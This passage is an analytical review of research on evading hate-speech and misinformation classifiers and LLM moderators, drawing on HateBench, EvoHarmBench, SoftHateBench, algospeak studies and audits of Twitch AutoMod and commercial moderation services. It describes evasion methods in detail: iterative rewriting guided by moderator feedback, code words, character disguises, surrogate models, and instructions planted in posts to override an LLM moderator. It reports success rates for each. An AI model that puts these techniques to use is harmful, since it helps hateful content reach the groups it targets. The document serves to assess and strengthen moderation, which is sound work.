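*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reran the direct attacks on the same 120 texts. The attacks' success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within 0.01 of the originals in eight of 12 comparisons, and within 0.05 in all 12. The published numbers are therefore reproducible, but the 120 texts may still not be a fair sample.

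The 120 texts were not quite a fair sample. Becker and colleagues found that the original team selected texts that OpenAI's service scored above 0.055, but counted a rewrite as successful if it scored below 0.37. Six of the texts started between those two scores, so they would have counted as evasion without any change. Texts from jailbroken LLMs were also under-represented, at 83% of the sample instead of the expected 95%.

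Becker and colleagues then drew a new random sample of 120 hateful texts, using the same thresholds to select the texts as to test them. Success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were on average 0.062 lower than in their rerun of the original sample. They attribute the drop mainly to the mismatched thresholds in the original sample, though they say chance may explain part of it.

The mismatch may matter less than Becker and colleagues suggest. It affected only OpenAI's service, whereas the drop of 0.062 was for the other two classifiers, whose thresholds were consistent. Even the original rates for OpenAI's service may be unaffected, because they match fractions of 114 texts rather than 120, as if the six texts had been left out. The borderline texts could still have made the sample easier for all three classifiers. But a rate of about 0.85 measured on 120 texts has a standard error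 of about 0.03, so two random samples could easily differ by 0.05. Their significance test gave a p-value of 0.0012, but it treated the 12 rates as independent even though all of them came from the same two sets of texts.

On the fresh sample, the synonym program that kept identity words succeeded on 77% of texts against Perspective and 93% against TweetHate. If the original hand labels also apply to this sample, the adjusted rates are about 73% and 93%. These estimates are more cautious than the headline rates of 97% and 98%, but they still mean that evasion usually succeeds.

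OpenAI had retired the moderation model used in the original study, so Becker and colleagues tested a September 2024 version of a newer one. It was somewhat more robust, and on the original 120 texts, five of the six methods succeeded less often than they had against the old model. The success rate fell most for the program that kept identity words, from 96% to 83%. The rate for the unrestricted version of that program rose slightly, from 97% to 99%, but three of the ten rewrites that Becker and colleagues read no longer targeted the same group, so the newer model may have been right to pass those. Character changes, the weakest method, still got 71% of the original texts and 67% of the fresh sample past the newer model.

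The replication also casts some doubt on the low figure for paraphrase. Becker and colleagues judged ten paraphrases per classifier and found three equivalent for Perspective, seven for OpenAI's newer model and eight for TweetHate. Under the original labels, all three shares were below 45%. Both teams used the same small paraphrasing model, and Becker and colleagues suspect that its safety training softened some of the texts. A different model might preserve more of the hate, so the adjusted paraphrase rates are the least certain in the table.

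The surrogate results held up better. On the fresh sample, between 21% and 52% of the rewrites prepared on a surrogate got past the real classifier, almost the same range as before. On the original texts, the highest rate rose from 50% to 60%, against TweetHate.

Becker and colleagues also generated a new collection with nine LLMs, including three more recent ones. GPT-4 and the newer OpenAI models produced no hateful texts, even with the jailbreaks, while an open model from Mistral produced 1,253 in 1,836 attempts. An LLM labelled most of the texts and agreed with human labels on 88% of the 900 texts checked. Rewriting texts from this collection gave success rates that were neither consistently higher nor consistently lower than the original ones. Safer LLMs may make it harder to generate hate speech with those models, but they do not make the classifiers harder to evade.

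### Fifty attempts

Most of the programs in these tests needed more attempts than a platform would probably allow. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) estimate that social media platforms usually limit users to 10 to 100 posts a day. At that rate, 329 queries from one account would take between three days and a month. The researchers therefore capped the evading program at 50 queries per text in their main experiment.

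Their classifiers targeted misinformation rather than hate speech. The four tasks were to recognise propaganda in single sentences, check claims against evidence, detect rumours in Twitter threads and identify extremely partisan news articles. Their method, TREPAT, has an LLM rephrase parts of the text and splits each rephrasing into small changes. It then tries combinations of these changes and keeps those that move the classifier's score furthest. A simpler variant submits the LLM's rephrasings without splitting them.

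The table shows the share of a fine-tuned BERT classifier's verdicts that changed. The older method first tests which words matter, as the programs in *HateBench* do, and then replaces single words.

| Text, with average length | Older word method | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences, 24 words | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Claims with evidence, 41 words | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
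| Rumour threads, 320 words | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Partisan news articles, 709 words | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The cap greatly limited the older method. On news articles with hundreds of words, that method used up all 50 queries without changing a single verdict. TREPAT did better because it does not have to test every word before it starts, but it still succeeded much less often on long texts than on short ones. Hateful posts are often short, so the first two rows are more relevant here. Classifiers based on Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, were not necessarily more robust than the smaller BERT.

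These rates are not directly comparable with the ones for hate speech, because they count any changed verdict, not only violating texts that passed, and are not adjusted for lost meaning. Przybyła and colleagues had two linguists compare successful rewrites, but only to judge which of two methods had preserved the meaning better. The linguists chose TREPAT's rewrite in between 64% and 75% of the comparisons in which they had a preference. The preferred rewrite can still be inaccurate, since the competing programs sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as replacing a newspaper's name with an unrelated word.

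The LLMs also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that strayed too far from the original. This would be a greater handicap with hate speech, where softening the language can remove the violation. But the handicap is not inevitable. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), 12 rounds of rewriting produced readable evasions of leading LLMs 80.3% of the time on average.

A query cap therefore narrows the evader's options without removing them. Of the five methods in HateBench, only paraphrase averaged fewer than 50 queries, and it also lost the hateful meaning most often. The surrogate method needs only one submission per finished text, but it succeeded less than half the time in most tests.

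### From a test rate to a share of posts

It would be a mistake to read a success rate of 0.97 as the share of hateful posts that get past Perspective. The denominator contains only texts that the classifier had already caught, and the rate assumes that someone tries to disguise every one of them. To estimate how much hateful text passes overall, one also needs the ordinary miss rate *m* and the share *u* of authors who rewrite their posts. If *a* is the adjusted success rate, then

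share that passes = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *u* × *a*.

Perspective missed 13% of the unaltered LLM-written hateful texts. The stronger synonym program had an adjusted success rate of 0.71, so if every author used it, about 75% of hateful texts would pass. If only one author in 20 used it, about 16% would pass, not much more than the 13% that pass without evasion. The same evasion method could therefore let most of a determined campaign's texts through but make little difference across a whole platform.

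Leaving out the texts that the classifier had missed slightly understates a determined evader's chances, because those texts need no rewriting. Requiring all three classifiers to have flagged a text probably has a similar effect, since it favours blatant cases over ones that only one classifier caught.

The success rate also depends on the threshold. In HateBench, a rewrite succeeded against Perspective only if its score fell below 0.356. A platform that automatically deletes posts only at much higher scores would let through some of the rewrites that the researchers counted as failures, although it might still send them to a reviewer.

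### Who could achieve these rates

Few people who post hate speech are likely to run a program that tests hundreds of variations of a post, and platforms rarely show users the score that such a program needs. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that a user would typically see only a decision, such as a rejected post. They deliberately kept the score requirement in TREPAT so that platforms could use it to test their own classifiers but evaders could not apply it directly. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users would evade a classifier.

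Posting limits do not apply when an evader scores drafts on a hosted service. Becker and colleagues queried Perspective once per second, similar to the free quota, and the stronger synonym program took a little over five minutes per text. A group preparing a campaign could easily wait that long, though it is slow for someone in the middle of an argument. Once Perspective closes, evaders will no longer be able to test drafts on it, but they could still use other hosted services.

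The surrogate tests are the closest match for an evader who sees only verdicts, because a surrogate can learn from verdicts alone. Their success rates, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, are a more reasonable starting point than 0.97, but they still need an adjustment for lost meaning. The tests also assume access to thousands of verdicts. Someone who collected them by posting publicly would have to publish thousands of hateful texts and would probably lose many accounts.

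Some people automate hate speech on a large scale. *HateBench* describes GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Bots using it published 15,000 posts in one day, around 10% of all posts on the site. The bots had no strict classifier to evade, so this case is not evidence that evasion succeeds.

Experiments on live platforms could settle more of these questions, but Przybyła and colleagues point out that they would be illegal in most countries and could spread the content that moderation is supposed to stop. They see no clear alternative to simulation. The simulations are limited too, because programs did all the rewriting. A person would usually have fewer attempts and no score to follow, but would know what the intended readers can understand. The programs lacked that knowledge and often ruined their rewrites by replacing the word that named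 the target.

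## Are large language models harder to evade than older classifiers?

The classifiers in HateBench had learned from labelled examples what to flag. An LLM moderator reaches its verdict differently. It receives the platform's written policy and the post together, as one text, and predicts the words that should come next. Because the instructions ask for a verdict, those words are a label such as "violates" or "permitted". If the platform can see the probabilities of the two labels, it can turn them into a score,

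score = P(violates) / [P(violates) + P(permitted)],

and set a threshold as it would for any other classifier. Some models write out their reasoning before they give the label.

Misspellings should matter less to an LLM, because it has learned from an enormous amount of carelessly typed text and can often infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence. It should also make better use of context. A platform can give it the comment that a post replies to, and the policy can explain that quoting an insult to condemn it is allowed. But LLMs still rely on misleading cues to some extent, as Yue and Vance found with the word "you".

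### Models that read a policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The user supplies a policy, and the model reasons about the text in writing and then labels it. According to TechInformed, the smaller one fits on a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with other models on three tests:

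| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column understate how well the models apply a single policy, because each model had to apply several policies to the same text and an answer counted only if every label was right. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. The tests in the other two columns are more like those used for older classifiers. ToxicChat consists of people's messages to a chatbot, so results on it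 are weak evidence of performance on social network posts. None of the three tests involved an evader who revised the text.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for platforms with too few examples to train on, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than a fast answer.

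Writing out reasoning makes a safety model slow. *RealGuard* (2026) presents safety models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that reason internally instead of in words and take 27 to 57 milliseconds per decision. That is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out. On a hypothetical platform with 100 million posts a day, a model that took 50 milliseconds per post would keep about 58 processors busy around the clock if each handled one post at a time. A model 14 times slower would need about 810 processors.

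OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and has Safety Reasoner assess only the content they select. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs after the user has received a response, and OpenAI intervenes later if necessary. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. In such an arrangement, a post that gets past the small classifiers never reaches the LLM, so the LLM's ability to read misspellings doesn't help.

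Following written instructions also creates a weakness that older classifiers don't have. A post can include instructions addressed to the model, which may obey them instead of the policy. OpenAI tested something similar with user messages designed to make the model say a phrase that its instructions forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, both somewhat worse than the models they were built from. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, which is not the models' intended use, so the rates may differ for moderation. Instructions to a machine would also look odd to human readers, which limits their use in a post meant to persuade or hurt people.

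### Misspellings and code words

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) tested whether LLMs can still detect misinformation written in different kinds of algospeak, or disguised wording. The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered up to five of the most telling words in each, one at a time, using seven kinds of algospeak. Seven LLMs then judged whether each version contained misinformation.

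Ordinary respellings and sound-alike spellings made little difference. Most of the models still caught more than half of the sentences with five words altered this way. Code words were far more effective at evading detection. For most of the models, two or three were enough for half the sentences to escape detection. Newly coined words fell in between.

A code word also keeps some readers from understanding the text. Fillies and colleagues asked the LLMs to reconstruct the original words, and GPT-4o mini succeeded only 40% of the time when a sentence contained a single code word. Readers who know the code would do better than the model, but others might not. However, the researchers didn't test people, and their results on misinformation may not apply to hate speech.

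Chinese offers more ways to misspell, because a writer can break a character into its visible parts or build it from lookalike symbols in other scripts. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 980 Chinese texts and gave the altered texts to 12 LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two annotators who saw the altered characters on their own identified 99% of them.

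The LLMs' miss rate on hostile and abusive texts rose by 6.1 percentage points on average, and by 12.5 points when the alterations covered the whole text. Their false positive rate rose by 4.7 points. These changes are modest, but individual verdicts were much less stable. Of the verdicts that were right on the original texts, 24% became wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because many wrong verdicts became right. Warning the models that a text might contain disguised characters helped very little. With lookalike symbols, for instance, the warning raised the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct from 76.2% to 77.6%.

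LLMs therefore handle fixed alterations to the text fairly well. But in both experiments, nobody changed the alterations after seeing which ones failed.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench*, by a team at Alibaba, tests what happens when the evader can respond. It starts from 5,002 texts posted on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. All of them escaped moderation until users reported them, and most used disguises such as homophones, split characters or coded expressions. The texts cover abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that steers users off the platform. Professional moderators recorded each text's real meaning and how it was disguised.

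The researchers sorted the texts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 with similar meanings and disguises. For each cluster, an LLM maintains a single rewriting strategy and refines it over 12 rounds:

1. The rewriting model applies the current strategy to every text in the cluster.
2. The moderator being tested blocks or passes each rewrite and gives its reason.
3. A comparison model sees the original beside the rewrite and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning has survived.
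4. A further model studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same texts.

A rewrite succeeds only if the moderator passes it and the comparison model rates it at least 3. The rating requirement excludes rewrites that pass only because the harm was removed. The table compares the share of original texts that each moderator missed with the success rate after rewriting. The last column covers only abuse, which is the category nearest to hate speech but also includes ordinary personal insults.

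| Moderator | Missed before rewriting | Success after 12 rounds | Success after 12 rounds, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
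| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The first column shows that the LLMs caught about 62% of the texts that had evaded the platforms' own systems. This is encouraging, but almost any other system would look good on a collection made up entirely of texts that one system missed. The collection also contains no harmless posts, so we can't tell how many of those the LLMs would have blocked.

The rise to 80.3% is harder to dismiss. Even if every text that passed at first also succeeded after rewriting, the evader must have got at least 68% of the initially blocked texts through. Most of the gains came in the early rounds. Each text went to the moderator perhaps one or two dozen times, fewer than the 50 queries that Przybyła and colleagues allowed. But the evader learned its strategy from the whole cluster, which took a few hundred submissions in all.

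Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, perhaps because an insult works only if the reader feels it, while an advertisement works as long as the reader can work out a phone number or account name.

### How much depends on the set-up

The evader in this test had an unusual advantage because the moderator explained every verdict, whereas platforms seldom tell users more than which rule they broke. The moderators also had instructions to pass a text when the evidence was insufficient. These lenient instructions were the same before and after rewriting, so they cannot account for the whole increase, but stricter ones might have lowered both figures.

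The researchers tested whether rewrites made against one LLM moderator would evade another. They took 1,000 final rewrites made against each of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini and submitted them to the other two, which had given no feedback on them. Between 49% and 55% evaded detection, 14 to 21 percentage points more than the same moderators had missed before any rewriting. That gain is roughly half the 36 to 41 points achieved when the evader could practise on the moderator itself.

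The choice of rewriting model mattered even more. In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did all the rewriting and comparing. When the researchers kept Gemini as the moderator but gave those jobs to Qwen3-32B, the success rate dropped from 73.0% to 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% that Gemini missed when nobody rewrote anything. With GPT-5.5, the rate was 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused most requests or produced harmless text. These low rates reflect the model used for evasion more than Gemini's strength as a moderator, since an evader would choose a model that complies.

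People also checked 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. They still found the harmful meaning in 84% of those the comparison model had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected. If the same shares hold for the leading moderators, the true average success rate is between two thirds and just over four fifths, depending on how many of the rejected rewrites got past the moderator. The paper calls its measure a conservative lower bound, but based on these numbers the true rate could be lower or higher. The comparison model also saw the original text, so its rating doesn't show that a reader who saw only the rewrite would understand it.

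### Fine-tuning on past cases

An obvious remedy is to train the moderator on a platform's large archive of past decisions. *EvoHarmBench* tested this by fine-tuning three small open models, each on 5,000 real posts from a production moderation platform, half of them harmful. It then repeated the 12 rounds of rewriting.

| Model | Success rate before fine-tuning | Success rate after fine-tuning |
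|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only the smallest model improved, and only slightly. Reruns on a sample of clusters typically differed by less than a point, so the gain may be real, but it would make little practical difference. Fine-tuning probably helped so little because the training posts showed the models how people had broken the rules in the past, while the evader could look for wording that none of those posts contained. The experiment doesn't rule out gains from a larger archive or from training on the rewrites themselves. Fine-tuning may also have helped with ordinary posts, which the test left out.

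### Hostile arguments in polite language

A hateful author can also try to evade a classifier without disguising any words. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) studies "soft hate", which argues politely for excluding or blaming a group. Such a text might combine a widely shared value, such as public safety, with a claim that the group threatens it, and leave the reader to draw the unstated hostile conclusion.

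Su and colleagues produced such texts by working backwards from openly hateful posts in six public datasets. An LLM extracted the hostile conclusion and the target group from each post, wrote a premise to support the conclusion, and split the premise into a shared value and a claim about the group. The finished text contains only the value and the claim. At each step, a search procedure kept the candidates that best supported the conclusion while being easy to follow. Trained annotators then selected 4,745 texts about 28 groups.

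Each text also has two subtler versions. One replaces the group's name with a coded or vague reference. The other turns the argument into a casual social media post, with disclaimers and hints in place of direct claims. The table gives the share of texts that 12 models flagged as hateful.

| Models | Open hate | Polite argument | Vague group | Casual post with disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned encoders | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
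| GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.3% | 53.1% | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| Four smaller general LLMs | 91.1% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| Three small safety LLMs | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| All 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

The general LLMs clearly did better than the encoders, but the selection of texts exaggerates the gap. A filter made of two encoders had already rejected soft texts that looked openly hateful, so the rest were bound to be difficult for similar models. The selection also exaggerates the fall from the first column, because an open post entered the collection only if most of 11 detectors had flagged it, and several of those detectors were among the 12 models tested.

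Some of the subtlest texts may not be hateful. When three annotators checked 500 sets of texts, a majority found a hostile message in 85% of the polite arguments, 76% of the vague versions and 64% of the casual posts. Even a perfect moderator would therefore flag only about 64% of the casual posts. GPT-5 mini flagged 49.8%, fairly close to that, while the average model flagged at most a third of the posts it should have. In about a third of the casual posts, the annotators couldn't tell which group the post was about.

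A model that flagged every argument about a minority would do very well in the table, so Su and colleagues ran a smaller test that also included texts arguing for the opposite, friendly conclusion. GPT-5 mini classified 72.6% of this mixture correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3%, although both had scored about 95% on HateCheck, an older test of more explicit hate speech. People agreed with the intended labels for 85.7% of a similar mixture.

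The models seem to recognise hostility when it is spelled out. Qwen3-4B flagged 23% of the casual posts as they stood and 92% when the researchers added the unstated premise. But the premise often comes close to stating the hostile view outright, so although this result shows what the model lacked, it doesn't show that the model could have inferred the premise itself. Written reasoning does not guarantee that a model will do so. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning model on which the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard is based, caught only 10.7% of the casual posts, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B caught 42.0%.

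It is also debatable whether a platform should flag all of these texts. Su and colleagues describe soft hate as avoiding explicit policy violations, and detection was weakest for politics and social class, where hostile arguments most resemble ordinary debate. The moderator can apply a platform's policy but can't decide what that policy should prohibit.

### One sentence, seven verdicts

LLMs also differ in how they score undisguised text. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined 125 groups with stock phrases to produce about 1.3 million sentences, 958,500 of them hateful. They scored every sentence with Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

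The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's service. The systems agreed most about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least about groups defined by education or shared interests. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored an average of 0.94 with Mistral's service and 0.42 with OpenAI's.

Two systems can give a sentence different scores and still classify it the same way, because each has its own scale. OpenAI's service seemed to flag sentences from about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.63. But some gaps were too wide for that to explain. Sentences that were positive about Black people but used a slur for them scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with Claude, which reacted to the slur, and between 0.02 and 0.14 with OpenAI's service, which reacted to the positive sentiment.

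Fasching and Lelkes gave the general LLMs no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see which definition each model would apply by default. A detailed policy would probably make the models' verdicts more similar. Where verdicts still differ, a post that one platform blocks could pass unchanged on another, so its author may not need to rewrite it. A miss rate measured on one LLM also may not apply to another, even under the same policy.

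### Which kinds of evasion are harder now

Simple misspellings and disguises developed to fool an older classifier work less well against LLMs, as the tests of Llama Guard 2 showed. LLMs are also somewhat more likely to catch polite hostile arguments, although most of the subtlest ones still get through. Code words still work until the moderator learns what they mean.

The advantage of LLMs over older classifiers is much less certain when an evader can keep revising, as in the tests by Przybyła and colleagues. No study has tested leading LLMs and older classifiers on the same hateful posts with the same rounds of rewriting, so the rates in *HateBench* and *EvoHarmBench* cannot be compared directly.

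Newer models have since surpassed the ones in these experiments and may well be harder to fool. In *EvoHarmBench*, more capable moderators did better on abusive texts, the category most relevant to hate speech. Rewriting succeeded on 95% of these texts against the small models and 62.5% against the leading ones. But evaders can use newer models too, and the success rate against Gemini ranged from 12% to 73% depending on which model did the rewriting.

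## How much hateful text gets past the classifiers that platforms run?

Outsiders can rarely find out how much hateful text gets past a platform's classifiers in ordinary use, because they can see what is still on the platform but not what it has removed. Tests on a live platform can also expose other users to hate speech. Testers can avoid this on the live-streaming site Twitch, where anyone can open a channel that nobody else watches.

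Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, used such private channels to audit AutoMod, the tool that screens the text chat beside a Twitch stream. AutoMod holds suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers choose which kinds of content it filters and how strictly, on a five-point scale that starts at no filtering.

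### 107,000 messages in an empty channel

The researchers ran the audit with three bots in December 2024 and January 2025. One posted messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and the third received Twitch's notices about messages that AutoMod held. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team used about 30 accounts. Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue, and the researchers counted these as caught. Most of them contained particular slurs, and the researchers suspect that an earlier, site-wide filter removed them.

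The main test used more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, with all of AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | Written by trained annotators to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written, mostly implicit | 7% | 2% |
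| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets from hate communities and their followers | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod therefore missed 78% of the hateful messages. On the two datasets of implicit hate taken together, it flagged only 6.8%.

The overall figure of 22% depends heavily on the mix of datasets. Judging by the datasets' approximate sizes, about three quarters of the hateful messages that AutoMod caught came from DynaHate, where it flagged harmless messages just as often as hateful ones. The 19% for SBIC is probably a better guide, because its posts came from real people and the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive.

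Streamers catch little more hate by making AutoMod stricter. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it flagged 5.3% of hateful messages at the weakest active setting and 6.4% at the strictest. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's community guidelines to seven language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the models did better than AutoMod on a sample of the same texts. But live chat has to appear almost at once, which limits how large a model Twitch can use.

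### What AutoMod reacted to

Three smaller tests suggest that AutoMod relies mainly on slurs and other sensitive words. In the first, the researchers took 110 offensive SBIC messages that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed, replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group, and resent them. AutoMod flagged all 110.

The second test measured how often AutoMod blocks harmless uses of sensitive phrases. The researchers picked 20 such phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, for example to educate people or support the group concerned. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. These rates are far above the 16% of harmless messages that AutoMod flagged in the main test because the researchers chose the phrases for their sensitivity.

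The third test altered sensitive phrases in ways meant to preserve their meaning. GPT-4o wrote sentences containing 50 such phrases in their original and altered forms. AutoMod flagged every unaltered phrase but missed 58% of those with sound-alike spellings, about 80% of those with added spaces or punctuation, and 96% of those with some letters masked. No program searched for alterations that would evade AutoMod, and nobody revised the ones it caught. AutoMod did recognise almost every altered version of a few very common slurs, so Twitch may have prepared for those. The researchers didn't ask readers whether they understood the altered phrases. Each version also appeared in a different sentence, so the alterations may not account for the whole difference.

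The datasets leave out much of what happens on Twitch. All the texts were in English, none came from Twitch chat, and the bots sent them one by one instead of as part of a conversation. Context might not have helped AutoMod, which flagged the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the researchers mixed in harmless ones. But the harmless messages were unrelated, so they provided little context. The audit also left out streamers' own lists of banned words, human moderators, and an optional tool that learns from the moderators' decisions.

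The datasets don't reflect how often people post each kind of hate. AutoMod catches more than 22% of hateful messages in live chat if most of them are blunt slurs, but it could catch less if regular users have learned what it blocks.

### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five hosted scoring services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The audit again used SBIC and ToxiGen, plus two datasets of more explicit hate, Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts). Each cell in the table gives the miss rate, then the share of harmless texts that the service wrongly flagged.

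| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI moderation | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 54% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

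The paper reports a miss rate of 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but its accuracy and false positive figures imply about 54%, which is the value in the table.

The services again had the most trouble with implicit hate. Every service missed more on ToxiGen than on Civil Comments, and Perspective's miss rate rose from 21% on Civil Comments to 75% on ToxiGen. Google's service missed little of the explicit hate, but only because it also flagged most of the harmless texts.

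Some of these misses come from the threshold rather than the model. Given a random hateful text and a random harmless one from ToxiGen, Perspective scores the hateful one higher 83% of the time. It could therefore have caught many more of the hateful texts at a lower threshold, but its false positive rate would have risen from a very low 1%. *HateBench* used a fairly low threshold, and Perspective missed only 13% of the hateful texts there, though those texts were also more explicit. A miss rate from an audit may not apply to a site that uses the same service with a different threshold.

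Hartmann and colleagues also compared eight target groups. Most of the services missed hate against disabled people especially often. Hate against Asian and Latino people also tended to go undetected, above all by Microsoft's service. False positives were more common in texts about Black and LGBTQ people. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

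Like the detectors in *HateBench*, these services rely on identity words, which helps explain the false positives. Replacing "straight" with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences raised the average score by 0.24. A hateful sentence that names no group can stay below the threshold.

Two of the researchers then read 1,086 of the misses on ToxiGen and HateXplain and classified their causes. Depending on the service, implicit hate made up 19–28% of their classifications, unfamiliar names for the target group 8–15%, and unusual spellings at most 3%. Misspelling may still be an effective way to evade the five services, because most of these texts weren't written to get past them. The researchers were also unsure about, or disagreed with, the dataset's "hateful" label in 19–30% of cases, so the true miss rates on these two datasets are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

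### Codes that people use in public

People who post on real platforms have reason to disguise what they write, and there is plenty of evidence that they adapt. Algospeak first attracted attention in news stories about TikTok. Fillies and colleagues cite a 2023 interview study in which Steen, Yurechko and Klug collected 70 examples from TikTok creators. The interviews show that creators change their wording because of moderation, but not how often the change keeps a video up.

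The far right also uses codes on TikTok. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examines the comments under one Daily Mail video about Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration. The video had 70 million views and about 131,000 comments within days. Two researchers sorted comments by hand and found emojis, numbers and symbols that stood for neo-Nazi and white supremacist ideas or for groups the commenters despised. Some users explained to others how to use the codes correctly.

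This study shows that people used coded language in TikTok comments, but it cannot show how often the code worked. The researchers saw only the comments that were still up, so they could not count coded comments that TikTok had already removed. They also could not tell whether a comment had survived because of its code. TikTok's classifier might have missed the same idea in plain words, or a moderator might have seen the comment and allowed it.

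### The price of a disguise

The more an author disguises a message, the fewer readers can follow it. Fillies and colleagues, whose tests on COVID-19 misinformation appeared earlier, built a model of this trade-off. Let *d* be the amount of disguise, *U(d)* the share of readers who still understand the message, and *D(d)* the probability that the classifier flags it. The author looks for the *d* that maximises

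*U(d)* × (1 − *D(d)*).

In this made-up example, a message's score is the share of readers who understand it multiplied by its chance of getting past the classifier. Every reader understands the plain message, but the classifier flags it 95% of the time, so it scores 0.05. A moderate disguise that 80% of readers understand and the classifier flags 40% of the time scores 0.48. A heavy disguise that only 20% understand and the classifier flags 5% of the time scores 0.19. The moderate disguise is the poster's best choice for a general audience. But in a community where 70% of readers know the code, the heavy disguise scores 0.67 and is the better choice.

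The model assumes that understanding declines along an S-shaped curve,

*U(d)* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*α*(*d* − *β*))),

where *β* is the amount of disguise at which half the readers lose the meaning and *α* determines how suddenly they lose it. Shared background knowledge raises *β*. Fillies and colleagues expect authors to stop just short of the point where most of their intended readers would be lost.

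The researchers estimated the curves by using the seven LLMs from their COVID-19 tests both as classifiers and in place of human readers. As the text was disguised more heavily, detection fell steadily in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of disguise, and understanding fell steadily in 33.

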